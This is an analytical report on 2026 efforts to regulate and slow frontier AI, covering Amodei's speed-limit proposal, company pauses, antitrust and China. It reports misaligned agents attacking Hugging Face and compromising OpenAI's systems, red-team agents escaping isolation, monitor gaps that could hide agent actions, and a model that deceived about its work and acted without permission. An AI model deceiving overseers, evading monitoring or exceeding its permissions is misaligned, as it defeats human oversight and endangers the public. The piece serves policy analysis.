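Critics also worry about capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both drafted proposals for the laws that would govern them. People often suspect that large companies want regulation to burden smaller rivals. That motive is less likely for Anthropic, because the size thresholds in its draft would exempt most small developers. Rinehart suggests another motive, that companies support federal rules because one predictable law is cheaper than many state laws and lawsuits.

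Neither motive makes a proposal bad, and the companies know more about their models than anyone else. But legislators should look closely at what a company's draft leaves out. Anthropic's draft would give the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act or California's report would. Requiring a judge's approval might be a reasonable protection against abuse, but it is also convenient for a company that might want to release a disputed model.

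### Regulators without enough people

All of these designs need competent staff. Private auditing still needs a regulator that can recognise a bad audit, and emergency powers are dangerous if the officials using them can't judge the evidence. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The EU, which has about 40 people in its AI safety unit, shows that a government can pass an ambitious law and still struggle to enforce it.

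More money would help. LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would supervise private auditors. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that leading AI companies earn annually, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

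Charging the companies is a more reliable option. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But the fees also made the FDA partly dependent on the companies it regulates. A similar fee for AI should therefore go into a common fund and be owed whether or not a company likes the result of its review.

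## Proposals and attempts to slow AI development

If governments and safety researchers can't work fast enough, the remaining option is to slow the growth of capabilities, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. If safety work lags by six months, lengthening the capability doubling time from four months to seven would shrink the gap from 2.8 times to 1.8 times, even if safety research got no faster.

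In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and didn't explain where a pause was needed, according to Inc. Russia. In 2025, the institute published another letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. AI Safety Newsletter reported that it had more than 50,000 signatories. Companies kept training stronger models after both letters.

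### A request for the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Dario Amodei and two other co-founders of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous in a copy of the list saved the day the letter was published (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

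The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They didn't yet ask any company to slow down, which probably made the letter easier to sign. The request was still useful, because a government that waits for more evidence needs some way to slow development if that evidence is worrying, and nobody has built one.

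"Pacing" is also a weaker word than "pausing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car. Pacing, in Eth's reading, means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless the driver can turn it off.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models then were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in complicated ways, so researchers can learn a lot from them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce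 the risk, if researchers used the time well.

He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own judgement, not a projection from a measured trend.

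His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each company gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
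- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

The evaluators come first because promises to slow down mean little if nobody can check them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for its first published estimate, and a bank can't normally decide what its supervisor may see. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators, which could give the evaluators firmer rights.

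### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last would let authorities halt the training or use of extremely capable models that don't meet safety standards, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

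Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Narrow exceptions would allow safety and alignment testing, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for the law.

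How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is at research, since the company can keep using its old model in the meantime. If the old model makes research s_old times faster than it would be without AI, the new model makes it s_new times faster, and the wait lasts W days, then the wait costs

W × (1 − s_old / s_new)

days of work with the new model. The table assumes that the old model makes research 1.7 times faster, the rough estimate for Anthropic in October.

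| Speed-up from the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| 4 times | 8 days | 35 days | 52 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 50 days | 75 days |

The limit would therefore slow development only a little while models improve gradually, but much more if one suddenly became far better at research. This is sensible because people most need time to study a model after a sudden jump. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait would also limit the chain to about four models a year. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow up to 26, so it would hardly restrain a fast loop.

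A waiting period is also easier to enforce than a limit on the rate of progress. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so nobody could have said whether the company had broken a legal limit of 2. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each human workday. This ratio is easier to calculate than acceleration, but it measures effort, and an agent's workday may achieve a little or a lot. OpenAI supports legally requiring companies to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly, which could help researchers develop better measures.

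Officials would still have to decide which models count as new, because developers often improve a model in many small steps. If every step restarted the wait, a developer could never use the model for research, but if small steps didn't count, it could avoid the wait by making only small ones. The safety exception is also hard to define, because training a model to stop cheating on coding tasks may make it a better programmer.

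The wait alone also wouldn't prevent full self-improvement. After 90 days, a company could let the model design its successor without any human involvement. Amodei calls full self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", so the law could prohibit it. The law would then have to define how much human involvement is enough, since a person who approves whatever the AI suggests adds little protection.

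Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). A permanent ban avoids the risk that companies will treat the end of a waiting period as permission to continue. But it has to apply before a superintelligent model exists, so officials would need a way to recognise which training runs might produce one.

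Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would be even harder to enforce, because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence beyond the human level.

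### What the companies paused

The pauses of 2026 are better evidence of what slowing down involves in practice than the proposals are. In the table, pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
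|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | A rebuilt checking system |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Agents had compromised its research systems | Research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | Different for each kind of work | New security controls |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
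| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, and no internet access |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security |
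| Anthropic, November | Weaknesses in detecting misuse | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better filters for misuse |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown in August might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October.

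None of these pauses lasted long enough to change the pace much. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks. The companies also continued much of their other work. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and working on products. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its current delay, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up some of the lost time.

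Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told CNBC. Her statement is consistent with the essay, but users and investors would have had trouble noticing any slowdown.

### The safety work that the pauses produced

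In August, OpenAI separated its riskier research from the internet and from other internal systems, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that drops this monitoring after a pause loses much of the benefit, so a short pause helps only if it leads to lasting changes.

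In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, including a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

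Outsiders haven't confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a separate pilot review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

During its delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That total doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but Anthropic used its own AI to find them, which supports the hope that better models can also speed up defensive work.

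Most of the work the companies describe is security and monitoring, which engineers largely knew how to do already. Installing known safeguards can take only a few weeks. Learning how to check the alignment of a much stronger model could take years, and nobody has tried a pause that long. So the pauses are good evidence that slowing down helps companies use existing safety techniques, but much weaker evidence that it helps researchers discover new ones.

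### Shelved models and broken pledges

In September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and OpenAI's openness about it. But Altman called the cancellation normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base, so the decision delayed a product more than it slowed the growth of capabilities.

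Companies have found it harder to keep promises to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early company policies all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In the first such policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the capability thresholds for each level of danger, and tests for warning signs, before it trained a model at the level below. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having published the detailed warning signs for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in 2024 and had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds.

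In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy may be a more honest description of what the company would have done anyway. But it weakens the pledge most when competitors are close, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Nine months later, Anthropic decided to delay its next model, which shows that it can still slow down voluntarily, but also that outsiders can't predict from the policy when it will.

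In September, OpenAI proposed a different kind of commitment, under which a developer would make a safety case before training a new frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it.

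A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must explain why training should be safe before it starts. The developer can show that its computers are secure and its monitors work, but because the model doesn't exist yet, it has to predict the model's abilities and behaviour from smaller models. If the developer accepts its own argument without outside review, the safety case may become paperwork for a decision it has already made.

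### Rivals and competition law

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay as "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month while Anthropic held back.

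An agreement between the companies would solve this problem but might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Altman said the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that didn't look like collusion or let the largest companies shut out competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint safety standards body by early 2027, but agreeing on a test is legally much safer than agreeing to delay products. The simplest answer to the antitrust objection is a statute that imposes the same wait on every company, so that rivals don't have to make a deal with each other.

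### China and the White House

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei estimates that US companies are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If a new model only raised the research speed-up from 1.7 to 2 times, four 90-day waits would set a US company back about 54 days a year, or 15% to 30% of that lead. If the new model made research ten times faster, the waits could set the company back almost 300 days. The objection about China is therefore strongest when AI speeds up research the most, which is when the speed limit is meant to apply.

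Amodei would protect the US lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This partly answers the objection. But export restrictions may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because China has little reason to accept a limit on its pace while the US is trying to keep it behind.

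In September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Neither step commits China to slow AI development, and its companies have released new flagship models nearly every month this year.

Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose template, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell from outside a data centre whether a model is being used to serve customers or to design its successor. Embedded evaluators could check this inside American companies. Chinese companies would have to let in evaluators the United States trusted, and American companies would presumably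 have to let in evaluators China trusted.

The Trump administration has blocked access to models when it saw an immediate security problem. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order took both models offline for at least a week. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, says officials worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. A user who asked the model to fix insecure code could learn from the answer how to exploit the original flaw. The government wanted Anthropic to fix this, but Mowshowitz argues that no company could fix it without making the model much worse at programming.

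The order shows that the government can use existing powers to halt a model within hours, at least when it can treat the problem as an export issue. It also supports a criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A power to slow development needs clear criteria and a way to appeal, or companies may have to meet conditions that nobody can satisfy.

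### Suspicion about motives

Anthropic made its proposals around the time of its stock market debut. It had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering by the time of the September essay, and it raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay. Critics suspect that the company presented an ordinary delay as a moral choice, or that it wants the government to hold back its rivals. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, had already responded to Anthropic's June report by telling Scientific American that he didn't think its call to slow down was genuine.

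The timing of the offering doesn't settle the question. Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its prospectus in late October, describing it as a step to protect its models from theft, so investors knew about it before they bought shares. Amodei described the delay as part of pacing the frontier a month later. Warnings about danger can make a company's products sound powerful, but telling investors that the next product will be late is unlikely to raise the share price.

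A mandatory wait would also do the most harm to whichever company had the best new model, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. The lead changes often, so Anthropic could either lose or gain from the rule it proposes, which makes its motive hard to infer. Legislators can judge the rule without knowing the motive, provided that they also get advice from people who don't own shares in an AI company.

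### Too much delay or too little

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei takes this delay seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His waiting period would reduce the delay by limiting only the use of new models to improve later ones. Under that rule alone, a hospital could use a new model while its developer waited to use it to improve the next one.

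A longer slowdown would be harder to justify if the risk were small. Suppose it delayed all of AI's benefits by a year, and that a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of them. The slowdown would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if the calculation included the other harm a catastrophe would do. But if researchers didn't use the year well, people would lose a year of benefits and the risk would stay the same.

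Other critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Casar says slowing development is not enough. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", although he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

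If Amodei is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days gives developers time to find and fix the faults in each new model, but Mowshowitz's argument implies that the wait could end with the most important problem unsolved. An agency could then extend the wait, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the research took, while companies and the president pressed it to stop.
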